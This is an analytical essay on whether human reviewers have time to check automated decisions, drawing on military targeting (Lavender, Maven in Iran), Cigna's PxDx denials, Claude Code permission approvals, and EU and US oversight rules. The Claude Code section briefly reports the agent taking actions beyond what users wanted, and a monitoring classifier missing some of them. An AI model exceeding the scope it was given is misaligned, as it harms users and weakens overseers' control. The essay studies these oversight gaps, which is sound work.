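Suppose a reviewer has 400 cases in an eight-hour shift, which leaves 72 seconds for each. With 800 cases, each gets 36. If the routine steps take 16 seconds per case, as in the earlier example of a review office, doubling the caseload cuts the time for thinking from 56 seconds to 20. That is a loss of nearly two-thirds, because the routine steps take as long as before.

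A reviewer who averages 72 seconds per case may spend much longer on the difficult ones. If nine cases in ten are easy and take 30 seconds each, the reviewer can spend seven and a half minutes on the tenth. If the average drops to 36 seconds and the easy cases still take 30, only a minute and a half is left for the hard one. When the average falls, difficult cases may therefore lose most of the time.

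This is workload-driven time pressure, since the office could hire a second reviewer or leave half the queue until tomorrow.

### Twenty seconds for a name on a list

The Israeli army used an AI system called Lavender in Gaza to mark people as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and so as potential targets for bombing. *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported how officers worked with the system.

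The army marked tens of thousands of people this way, according to the extract in Longreads (2024). Early in the war, officers had general approval to adopt the system's lists without having to check why it had picked somebody or look at the raw intelligence. One source normally spent about "20 seconds" on a target before authorising a bombing, only to make sure the person was male. Common Dreams quotes an officer, B., who said that a human had to verify the target for "just a few seconds".

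The Israeli military disputes this account, saying that the computer's data is only advisory and that humans still make the key targeting decisions (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). That reply doesn't address the officers' description of how they made those decisions. Someone who authorises a strike after looking at a name for 20 seconds has still made the decision, at least formally.

The 20-second figure is one person's recollection, not a measurement. +972 Magazine (2024) relies on six intelligence officers, identified only by initials. Six people are too few to establish how long officers took on average, and those who found the practice disturbing may have been more willing to talk. But the conduct they described reflects badly on them, so they are less likely to have invented it.

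What the officers checked matters more than how long they took. Checking that a target was male could show that the system had marked a woman by mistake, but not that it had mistaken a male civilian for a fighter. Abraham's investigation put the system's error rate at about 10%. At that rate, a list of 1,000 men would include roughly 100 by mistake, and this check would remove none of them, even if it took 20 minutes. To find them, an officer would have needed to examine the intelligence behind each name.

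The shortage of time is hard to blame on events. An army may know where a person is for only a few minutes, and that could rush the decision to strike, but officers could have examined whether he belonged to an armed group before anyone went looking for him. Reviewing 10,000 names for 20 seconds each takes about 56 hours. Ten minutes each would take about 1,670 hours, which 21 officers could finish in ten eight-hour days. That would be a considerable burden for an army at war, but whether to take it on is a question of staffing and priorities.

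### A thousand targets in a day

The war between the United States and Iran began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli airstrikes. According to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026), senior US officials said that the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them. Maven began in the 2010s to help analysts review large amounts of video. Google withdrew from the work in 2018, and the data company Palantir took it over. Defense One (2026) describes today's version as a set of components for tasks such as command and control, target intelligence and damage assessment. It also includes Anthropic's chatbot.

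US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign against Iran and more than 2,000 by 5 March, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). GZERO Media's *How AI is being used in the Iran war* (2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which ran the campaign, as saying that AI tools sifted vast amounts of data in seconds and helped leaders decide faster than the enemy could react. Cooper also said that humans would always make the final decisions about what to shoot.

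An article in War on the Rocks divides a day by those 1,000 strikes and gets roughly 86 seconds per targeting decision. Treating this as the review time assumes that one team considered the targets one after another, day and night, starting when the war did. If 20 teams had worked in parallel, each decision could have had almost 29 minutes. Planners could also have examined many of the targets weeks earlier, and The Decoder reports that Central Command did review targets before the operation. But if every strike had to go through the same overworked commander, that person may have had less than 86 seconds for each. The figure indicates the tempo of the campaign, but it can't replace a log of how long people looked at each target.

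The same article describes a problem that more time wouldn't solve. Software that sorts and ranks targets also determines which options a commander sees, so a commander could study every recommendation for an hour without learning what the system had left out.

Some of the time pressure in such a campaign is outside the attackers' control. A mobile missile launcher, for example, may drive away before anyone has finished checking it. But the attackers chose when the war would begin, so they could have checked buildings and other fixed targets for as long as they liked beforehand.

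### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, at least two strikes hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during lessons. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026), a radio interview with one of the journalists who investigated the attack, reports that at least 156 people died, including 120 children and 26 teachers. Other counts differ slightly, and Klare's is over 170. President Trump at one point claimed, without evidence, that Iran was responsible. The US broadcaster NPR has since confirmed that a preliminary Pentagon investigation found the United States responsible.

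The reasons for the mistake are much less certain, because public information about them comes mainly from anonymous sources. Military Times reports that, according to CNN's sources, Central Command created the coordinates from information that the Defense Intelligence Agency had not updated to show the school. Bloomberg News reported that Pentagon investigators had found that flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and an over-reliance on AI contributed to the mistake. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* repeats this finding and adds that the full report remains unpublished.

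Mehr News Agency, an Iranian outlet, cites Bloomberg as reporting that a lack of time to validate targets also contributed. By the same account, Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody on it examined the site before the attack. This second-hand version needs confirmation, because Iranian media have an obvious interest in choosing the most damaging details. If it is right, the staff cut would be a clear case of time pressure caused by workload.

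It is still not publicly known whether Maven recommended the school as a target, whether anyone checked that target, or how long any check took. The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether the military used an optional vetting step. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip that step on the first day of a campaign, but that is an opinion about what should have happened.

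"Over-reliance on AI" could also describe quite different mistakes. An analyst might have approved a recommendation without reading it, or several people might have read it carefully but checked it against the same outdated database that the software had used. More time would have helped the careless analyst. The careful reviewers would still have confirmed the error, like the nuclear operator comparing two displays that share a faulty signal, because they needed a recent satellite image. According to Mehr's account, such images had shown a school there for years.

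The Pentagon says its investigation is ongoing and it has no updates. Officials told Bloomberg the report had been all but complete for several months, and sources said advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted to hold it back until after the November elections at the earliest. A bill in the House of Representatives would make the Pentagon send its final report to a congressional committee within 30 days of completing it, but the Pentagon could delay that deadline by saying the work is unfinished.

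Palantir has since upgraded Maven to re-examine the underlying intelligence before making a recommendation, according to a Bloomberg report that Keating cites. The upgrade is a sensible precaution against old data, but it doesn't prove what caused the strike, since a company might make the same change after any public failure.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, US forces prepared to board a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East because a false intelligence report indicated that it was carrying components for nuclear weapons. CNN revealed the incident on 18 September, citing four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

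An analyst had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report and sent it out, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*. CNN's sources did not make clear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. Neither the Pentagon nor the command where the analyst worked has issued an official statement.

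The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* says that military aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely, realised that AI had produced its contents, and stopped the operation. Keating, however, writes that CNN's coverage leaves it unclear how the error came to light. If the fuller account is right, the check succeeded, and officials still had time for it because cargo ships are slow and the boarding teams were still getting ready.

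The commanders who first acted on the report may not have known that it contained automated advice, because it looked like any other intelligence report. Someone who knows that a chatbot identified the cargo has more reason to ask for the manifest than someone who thinks an experienced analyst did. Extra minutes would have helped the commanders more if the report had been labeled as containing automated advice.

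Keating calls the episode a textbook example of automation bias. That could be right, but haste or carelessness could also have produced the false report, and CNN's sources don't explain what contrary evidence the analyst had or how long the analyst took. Keating also quotes Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, who says bad intelligence officers failed to question their sources long before AI. She thinks AI makes it easier to feel confident while knowing less about where the data came from.

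On 16 September, two days before CNN's story, witnesses at a congressional hearing warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled military decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Their testimony doesn't measure what reviewers did in Iran. Cooper's assurance that humans make the final decisions doesn't answer their warning, because a person can make a final decision without having had time to check whether the computer has identified the target correctly.

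### 1.2 seconds at Cigna

Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, handles some claims with a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described it, based on internal documents and interviews with former staff. The company has a list of the tests and treatments it accepts for each illness. When a claim doesn't match the list, the software marks it for denial. One of Cigna's doctors then signs off on a batch of denials electronically, without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

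At an average of 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 decisions come to about 100 hours of work. The average comes from company documents, so it is stronger evidence than one officer's memory. But it doesn't mean that a doctor looked at each claim for 1.2 seconds, because times this short mostly measure how long it takes to click. A former Cigna doctor said that it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time", or 0.2 seconds each.

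Cigna also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how many of these cases they had cleared. One director denied 121,000 claims in two months. Even working on nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, that director would have had less than 10 seconds per claim, which is too little time to read the files.

Cigna points out that the reviews happen after the patient has received the service, so they affect who pays and not whether the patient gets care. No emergency required this pace, since a claim can wait until next week without putting anyone in danger.

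Cigna reviewed these claims quickly to save money. Former executives said the usual process, with a nurse and then a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars per denial, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay many small claims. In 2014, the company considered adding a nerve test to the list. Its staff estimated that this would lead it to deny more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim. A full review could have cost more than that, so the change would save money only if reviewers spent little time on each denial.

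Alan Muney, the doctor whose team developed the system, told the reporters that manual reviews would be an "administrative hassle" and require hiring many more medical directors. He has a point about staffing. At five minutes each, 300,000 claims would take 25,000 hours, or about two months of full-time work for 78 doctors. But an insurer that can't afford to have its doctors read the files could stop presenting the result as a doctor's judgement.

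Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings by automatically approving claims with the correct diagnosis codes. When the reporters asked whether its doctors could reject claims without examining them, the company called that description "incorrect" but repeatedly declined to give details. The system may have sped up approvals, but that would not explain the denials, since the same list of codes can be used both to approve claims and to reject them.

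#### One denial that was wrong

Nick van Terheyden, a physician with pain in his bones, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not "medically necessary". He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no previous deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer decided that it had been justified, and Cigna eventually paid.

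The second doctor gave the case individual attention but still reached a conclusion that the independent reviewer rejected. The extra time did not help, because the reason for the denial was bad.

One case can't show how many of the other denials were wrong. Many may have been correct under the patients' insurance plans, and a good list could produce correct denials without any human thought. Appeals won't reveal the error rate either, because Cigna estimated in an internal document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. On that estimate, about 285,000 of 300,000 denials would stand without another review.

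#### The lawsuits

Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. They argue in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) that its doctors used PxDx to deny thousands of claims without meaningful medical review. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case continue. He allowed claims for unfair competition and for breach of fiduciary duty, the duty to act in plan members' interests. He drew on Cigna's own requirement that a doctor evaluate the need for care, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025).

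Three of the six plaintiffs couldn't pursue claims about PxDx because the judge agreed with Cigna that they lacked standing to claim PxDx was used to deny their treatment. Cigna supported its argument with a sworn statement from one of its doctors, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" and that its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims broke the federal law on employee benefits.

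Another plaintiff left the case on 12 August 2026 under the *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026), leaving two named plaintiffs. Twelve days later, both sides filed the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which asked the judge to approve a new timetable. The plaintiffs would ask by 29 October to represent a wider class of patients, and written arguments on this request would continue until March 2027. The existing schedule sets the trial for the end of November 2027. The court has not yet decided whether the reviews were lawful.

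The evidence may eventually be more informative than the verdict, because it might show what the doctors saw on their screens before they clicked. Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and its witnesses are giving testimony that will also be used in a similar case in Connecticut.

### Approving what a software agent does

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask the user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. Anthropic doesn't report how long people spend on each request, but it suggests that a rate this high means many users are clicking by reflex.

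The company was using these figures to promote auto mode, in which a classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and dangerous, handles most approvals. It had an interest in making manual review look bad, which is a reason to treat the figures with caution, though it has also published unfavorable results about its product.

A software agent pauses until the user answers, so the time pressure comes from the number of requests, which Anthropic puts at dozens or hundreds a day, often in the middle of other work. A developer who spent 30 seconds on each of 200 requests would lose an hour and 40 minutes a day, nearly all of it on harmless commands. This load probably explains the approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe.

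#### What a 97% approval rate means

A high approval rate doesn't show that people are approving dangerous commands. Suppose an agent asks to run 1,000 commands, 10 of them dangerous, and two reviewers each approve 97%. The careful reviewer rejects all 10 dangerous commands and another 20 that look doubtful. The careless one rejects 30 at random and will probably approve all 10 dangerous ones.

A 97% approval rate is evidence of bad reviewing only if enough of the requests deserved rejection. If a tenth were dangerous, a reviewer with that rate would have missed most of them, but most requests are probably routine.

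Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they don't accept everything it proposes. But a user may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, whereas there is often nothing to object to in a command that lists the files in a folder. The difference between 39% and 3% suggests that users pay more attention to plans, but it also reflects their preferences.

The 97% approval rate also leaves out actions that users approved in advance by turning off permission requests. Anthropic found that 62% of users had used a mode that skips permission checks or had clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are direct instructions to the computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks already off.

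#### A planted dangerous command

Anthropic also paid for an experiment in which the number of bad requests was known. A research company had 1,053 professional testers work on coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The dangerous command would not run even if a tester approved it. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not that the experiment was about the permission requests.

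The testers caught the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. Only 6 of the commands that the testers caught got past the classifier, so adding such quick human review as a second check would have raised the total from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue could explain the drop, but so could learning, since testers who have seen 50 harmless requests can reasonably expect the next one to be harmless too. The testers who reached 50 requests may also have been those who clicked fastest from the start.

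The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a bad command would have had no consequences for them. A developer might be more careful with a database that their employer depends on. Even so, 13.6% is very low for commands the researchers chose to be obviously dangerous, and real mistakes are often subtler. In Anthropic's tests, an earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for people who carefully review every action.

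Its evidence from real use is weaker than its experimental evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so people with riskier projects may have preferred to approve actions themselves.

Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions have started in auto mode by default for most individual and team subscribers. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, who then has far fewer requests to consider.

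### What review times can and can't show

The four records differ in how much weight their numbers can bear:

| Record | Time per case | Where the number comes from | What limited the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavender | About 20 s | One officer's recollection | Mainly the length of the list |
| US strikes on Iran, first day | 86 s | A day divided by 1,000 strikes | A tempo the attackers chose, and perhaps moving targets |
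| Cigna | 1.2 s | Internal company documents | The cost of doctors' time |
| Claude Code | Not reported | Approval records and a planted command | The number of requests |

A very short review is good evidence that the reviewer contributed little, since nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. It is much weaker evidence that the decision was wrong, because if a person approves everything, the results are exactly as good as the machine's. Over 10,000 cases, such a reviewer would let through one mistake if the system's error rate were 0.01% and 1,000 if it were 10%, with identical review times.

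Longer times are harder to interpret. Twenty seconds may be enough for an expert to answer a narrow question, such as whether two photographs show the same building. Someone else may also have spent a week on the case before it reached the reviewer. A daily total doesn't show whether reviewers slowed down when something looked wrong, as one would hope.

Organisations often defend their systems by pointing out that a human makes the decision, and critics often reply by citing how many seconds each review took. Neither fact shows what share of decisions were wrong or what share of errors the reviewers caught. An organisation can estimate the share of errors caught by planting test cases, as in Anthropic's experiment. It can estimate the share of wrong decisions by having independent people re-examine a random sample, including cases where nobody complained.

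Auditing a sample of denials needn't be expensive. If Cigna had picked 400 of the 300,000 denials at random and paid outside doctors to spend 15 minutes on each, that would have taken 100 hours, about as long as its own doctors spent on all 300,000. If the outside doctors had found that 10% of the sample were wrong, the rate for all the denials would probably have been between 7% and 13%, or 21,000 to 39,000 people with a bill they didn't owe.

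## Where deliberation can be placed when the moment of action allows none

Unlike an insurer's reviewers, a driver two seconds from a crash can't be given more time. People can weigh the evidence for braking only before or after those two seconds. Laws that require human oversight rarely specify when this deliberation should happen.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or emergency patients. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to do five things, and time pressure affects each differently:

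| What the overseer must be able to do | Possible with no discretionary time? |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Training can provide the understanding, but the person will rarely spot a fault in the case at hand |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Yes, but being aware of it doesn't leave time for a check |
| Interpret the output correctly | Yes, if it is as simple as "Brake" |
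| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Only as a reflex, unless the person decides beforehand or can reverse the result later |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Sometimes, if the person is ready and a safe state exists |

Article 14 requires the provider to make these things possible "as appropriate and proportionate", so an overseer who runs out of time hasn't broken it. The article sets no minimum time for a check, so a provider could install a stop button that nobody can reach in time and claim to have complied. The word "effectively" ought to rule that out, but no court has had to decide.

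The duty about automation bias seems the weakest, because a reviewer who knows all about the bias can still have 300 cases to finish by five o'clock.

Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. In Baum and Laux's terms this is a gate, because a delay in confirming the match blocks the action. If each person independently missed half of the false matches, together they would miss only a quarter, but they would miss more if both relied on the same blurred photograph. Governments can drop the requirement for police and border control where the law considers it disproportionate.

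These design requirements do not apply yet, because an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the part of the Act that contains Article 14 (Steptoe, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of a product (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act*, 2026). Organisations must already take steps to improve their staff's understanding of AI, which may help a little with the duties that depend on training.

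Even then, Article 14 mostly won't apply directly to drivers, pilots and missile-defence crews, who make some of the fastest decisions. According to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act, only a few articles apply to AI in products listed in Section B of Annex I, and Article 14 is not one of them. The list includes cars and civil aircraft, which have their own safety rules. The Act also excludes military systems.

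### What the US weapons directive requires

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), requires designers to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" when commanders and operators use force. It doesn't define "appropriate", and Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) criticises this ambiguity. The think tank CNAS (2023) points out that changing the phrase would have been significant because it has been central to the American position in United Nations talks.

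An operator with no discretionary time can comply with this wording, because it doesn't specify when anyone must exercise judgement. The directive is more precise about limits set in advance. A weapon must finish its attack within a time and area that match what its commander and operator intended, or else stop or get the operator's input before continuing. For example, a commander might spend a morning deciding that a drone may attack radar stations inside a five-kilometre square for 20 minutes, so that nobody has to deliberate when the drone finds one.

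Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. Systems that defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against time-critical or mass attacks are exempt if an operator supervises them and their intended targets are equipment, not people. They must still pass realistic tests. Treating missile defence as a special case makes sense, but the exemption depends on what a weapon is meant to hit, and the Patriot battery in Kuwait killed two airmen because it mistook their aircraft for a missile.

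The directive doesn't cover cyber operations, and its 2023 wording may be out of date. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that.

Military planners are also considering a smaller role for humans. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026. The doctrine envisages future systems in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it, and gives the speed of future warfare as a reason fully autonomous systems may be necessary. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That could be consistent with the doctrine, since the official was describing current practice.

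### Before the event: thresholds and rehearsal

People can decide in advance how certain a machine or a soldier must be before acting. Michael Santoro, a management professor, illustrates the trade-off in an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point. Intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, and soldiers see one approaching that may be carrying explosives or a family. If they demand more certainty before firing, they will kill fewer civilians but let more attackers through.

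Santoro argues that leaders should settle this trade-off beforehand instead of leaving it to individuals under fire. A simple version of the rule is to fire only if:

p > F ÷ (F + M)

Here p is the probability that the van is hostile, F is the harm done by attacking a harmless van, and M is the harm done by letting a hostile one through. The threshold is 90% if leaders judge F to be nine times as bad as M, and 75% if they judge it to be three times as bad. Leaders could take months to choose this ratio, and a system could then apply it almost instantly.

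The rule works only if the probability is accurate. If vans that the software rates as 90% likely to be hostile are hostile only 70% of the time, soldiers will attack three times as many harmless vans as they expect. A threshold that suits one situation can also be wrong for another. The Patriot settings were designed for heavy missile attacks but were used in a war with few missiles and thousands of friendly flights. Leaders therefore have to decide in advance when crews should change settings.

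Teams can also rehearse responses. Neerincx and colleagues recommend "plays", an idea borrowed from sport, in which everyone learns a coordinated sequence of actions that the team can start quickly. A missile-defence crew could have a play for an unexpected contact, in which one member calls a neighbouring unit while another checks whether the contact is climbing. The recommendation comes from a literature review and expert workshops, not from a test of whether plays reduce overreliance.

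Hospitals do some of their thinking before an emergency. When someone's heart stops, an automated defibrillator analyses the heart's rhythm and advises whether to give a shock. The rescuer shouldn't stop to debate the advice, because engineers and doctors have already decided which rhythms need a shock, and pausing chest compressions harms the patient. A patient and doctor can also decide weeks earlier that the patient doesn't want resuscitation, a decision that needs far more thought than whether to press the button.

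### During the event: buying time

A holding action can turn a split-second decision into a slower one. Suppose a car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour detects an unidentified object 200 metres ahead. If it keeps its speed, it must start braking hard within about 5.5 seconds to stop in time. If it immediately slows to 50 kilometres an hour, braking gently at 3 metres per second squared, it has about 11 seconds before it must brake hard. The car gains time because it approaches more slowly and needs less distance to stop. If the object turns out to be a plastic bag, the car can speed up again.

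The car has to start slowing by itself, because asking the driver for permission would use up the time slowing is meant to save. The action also has to be safer than carrying on. Slowing suddenly could cause a crash if a lorry is close behind, and an aircraft can't stop in the air while its pilots think.

Cyber defenders can sometimes gain much more time. If software detects signs that an attacker controls an office computer, it can disconnect the machine from the network and leave the investigation to a person. If the disconnection was a mistake, an employee loses an hour or two of work. Disconnecting the server that holds a hospital's patient records could be much more dangerous, so the hospital has to decide beforehand which machines its software may disconnect without a person's approval.

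People also need to know what will happen when a holding action ends. Putting the Patriot launchers on standby was a holding action, but the officer who ordered them to "ready" didn't realise, or had forgotten, that this would launch a missile.

### By sorting: more time for doubtful cases

An organisation with many cases can let routine ones through without review and give reviewers more time for the rest. Suppose a machine makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of which are wrong. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each needs eight hours and 20 minutes and catches perhaps 5 of the errors. In the same time, the reviewer could spend five minutes on each of 100 cases.

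If those 100 cases include 30 of the errors and the reviewer catches 80% of them, that makes 24. If the organisation picks the 100 at random, they will include only about 5 errors, and the reviewer will catch 4. Nearly all of the benefit therefore comes from picking the right cases. (These numbers are invented.)

The other 20 errors get through without any human check, and they may be the machine's most confident mistakes. If the reviewer checked a random sample of 50 of the 900 cases that went through, they would probably find about one error. That would do little to protect people directly, but over several weeks the samples would show whether the sorting was working.

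Organisations should also sort decisions by what could go wrong. An insurer can let its software approve claims automatically and require a person to read the file before denying one. Wrong approvals cost the insurer money, but no patient ends up with an unexpected bill.

Neerincx and colleagues recommend sending urgent tasks to people immediately and letting the machine handle routine ones. This could help a busy team, and they cite a real command-and-control setting where such an arrangement improved efficiency. But urgent cases aren't always uncertain. The response to a cardiac arrest is mostly settled, whereas a puzzling blood test may need an hour of a doctor's attention tomorrow.

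Sorting can't help a driver, who has only one obstacle to deal with.

### After the event: correcting the rules

Reviewers can take as long as they need to examine a past decision. They can compare the machine's advice with what happened, then change a threshold, a display or the training. Neerincx and colleagues recommend regular debriefings for this reason. Uber's changes after the Tempe crash show how much a review can improve a system, but also that improvements may come too late for the person who was harmed.

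How quickly people learn from reviews depends on how many cases they have. If reviewers find no errors in n randomly chosen cases, the true error rate is probably below about 3 ÷ n, so they need around 3,000 error-free cases to be fairly confident that it is below 1 in 1,000. A large insurer can process that many claims in a day, but Patriot batteries fired in only 11 engagements during the 2003 Iraq war. Missile-defence crews therefore have to learn mostly from simulations, exercises and near misses.

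Later review also helps some victims more than others. An insurer can repay a patient with interest, but an army can't undo a strike, so a promise to review the decision afterwards is a poor substitute for prevention when the harm is permanent.

### Which approach fits which decision

The discretionary times in this table are rough estimates, except that the driver's figure draws on measured takeover times:

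| Decision | Main source of pressure | Likely discretionary time (estimate) | Is waiting safe? | What fits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency resuscitation | Event | 0 to 5 seconds at each check of the heart's rhythm | No | A rehearsed protocol, then a debriefing |
| Emergency-room diagnosis | Event and workload | None for a collapsing patient, 2 to 30 minutes for many others | Often, if staff monitor the patient | Treating immediate dangers first, then judging before seeing the advice in doubtful cases |
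| Driver takeover | Event | 0 to 3 seconds | Only if the car can slow down safely | Automatic slowing and earlier requests |
| Missile defence | Event | 0 to 30 seconds | Rarely | Preset limits, rehearsal and a second source of identification |
| Planned strikes | Mostly workload | Hours to days | Usually, for fixed targets | A first judgement from independent intelligence, then a checklist |
| Cyber defence | Event and workload | None in a fast attack, minutes to hours for a software fix | Only if defenders can contain the threat | Automatic isolation, then human review of lasting changes |
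| Claims review | Workload | Minutes to days, with enough staff | Usually, if the patient has already had treatment | A question or checklist for doubtful denials, plus random audits |

Deliberative support tools fit best where time pressure comes from workload. In the emergency room, they suit some patients but not others, and a doctor may treat both kinds in the same hour.

One person in a team may have time to think when another doesn't. During a resuscitation, the person doing chest compressions can't consult a checklist, but a leader with free hands can use the interval between rhythm checks, usually about two minutes, to go through possible causes of the cardiac arrest. An extra person can therefore create discretionary time without lengthening the time window, if they have no urgent task of their own.

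A claim can safely wait only if the patient can get treatment before it is decided. If a hospital won't operate until the insurer agrees, a week's delay could do serious harm, and the insurer should hire more reviewers instead of letting the queue grow.

### Should the main control be at design time?

Santoro thinks a human who can override a military system at the last moment is least reliable in the situations where people most want one, because an operator in combat is under stress and often knows no more than the system does. He would have operators watch for signs that the whole system is going wrong, such as an unusual pattern of attacks, instead of second-guessing each attack.

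One objection is that designers can't foresee every situation. Santoro replies that if a situation is too unusual for a model trained on extensive data, a single exhausted person is unlikely to do better. That is sometimes true, but people and machines may fail differently. The fire lieutenant who ordered his crew out of the house didn't understand the fire, but he could tell something was wrong and chose the safer action. Designers can similarly make software stop or ask for help when a case is unfamiliar, but they have to make sure it can recognise such cases.

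By contrast, Ray Ramos, a former Ranger platoon leader, thinks it would be a mistake to let machines decide whether to fire in close combat, because soldiers have to judge people's intentions in confusing surroundings. He holds this view despite an error he describes in *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026). During a 27-hour battle in Afghanistan in 2009, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was approaching, so he authorised his men to fire. They fired at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

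Ramos's own experience is odd evidence for this, because human judgement failed in that case. He accepts that AI might have helped by pointing out contradictions in the reports. But the case doesn't support automatic firing either, because software given the same reports could have made the same mistake. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, so the disagreement is mostly about crowded places, where a soldier may notice things that the software doesn't record.

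Monitoring for system-wide failure also allows some errors before anyone raises the alarm. Suppose a system meant to be wrong in 2% of strikes is wrong in 10%. If the monitors raise the alarm after the third confirmed error, they will wait for about 30 strikes on average, and longer if confirming an error takes weeks. The alarm can only prevent later errors, so a planned strike still needs its own check.

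Deliberating early doesn't guarantee good decisions. Uber's engineers had plenty of time when they chose to suppress emergency braking, and Boeing had years to test its assumption about how pilots would react. Deliberating during design is most useful when designers test the whole response with slow or distracted people and outsiders can challenge the results.

### Is human review at machine speed a fiction?

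An opinion article in The Cipher Brief describes a dilemma in which there is little point in using a machine if a reviewer redoes its work, but there may be little point in having the reviewer if they don't.

This overstates the problem, because checking an answer can be much faster than finding it. A machine may search a million photographs to find one person, but a reviewer needs to compare only two to notice that it found the wrong person. The article accepts that reviewers sometimes catch obvious errors that AI is bad at recognising. The dilemma is real when a check takes as long as the original work, or when the reviewer sees only the machine's conclusion.

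The article's strongest example is cyber defence. It cites the Zero Day Clock, a tracker run by security researchers, which measures the average time between a software flaw's disclosure and the first known attack using it. That average fell below one month in 2025 and below one day in 2026, and the tracker projects that it will fall below one hour by the end of 2026.

Suppose a person takes two hours to approve a fix. If the time to the first attack is exponentially distributed, a common model for waiting times, the chance that the attack comes before approval is about 8% when the average time is one day and about 86% when it is one hour. These figures exaggerate the danger to any one organisation, because the first attack will probably hit somebody else.

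Installing every fix automatically can also be dangerous. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some in hospitals and airports. Installing it on a few machines first would have limited the damage. It is often better to contain the threat automatically, try the fix on a small scale, and have a person approve the wider release. That person can then consider the trial results as well as the machine's recommendation.

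### Extended meaningful human control

Diplomats and lawyers often demand "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons, which means more than having a person present or pressing a button. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, extend the demand to software that only advises. Under their standard, people must be able to:

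- assess whether the machine's claims are true
- form a considered judgement about its recommendation
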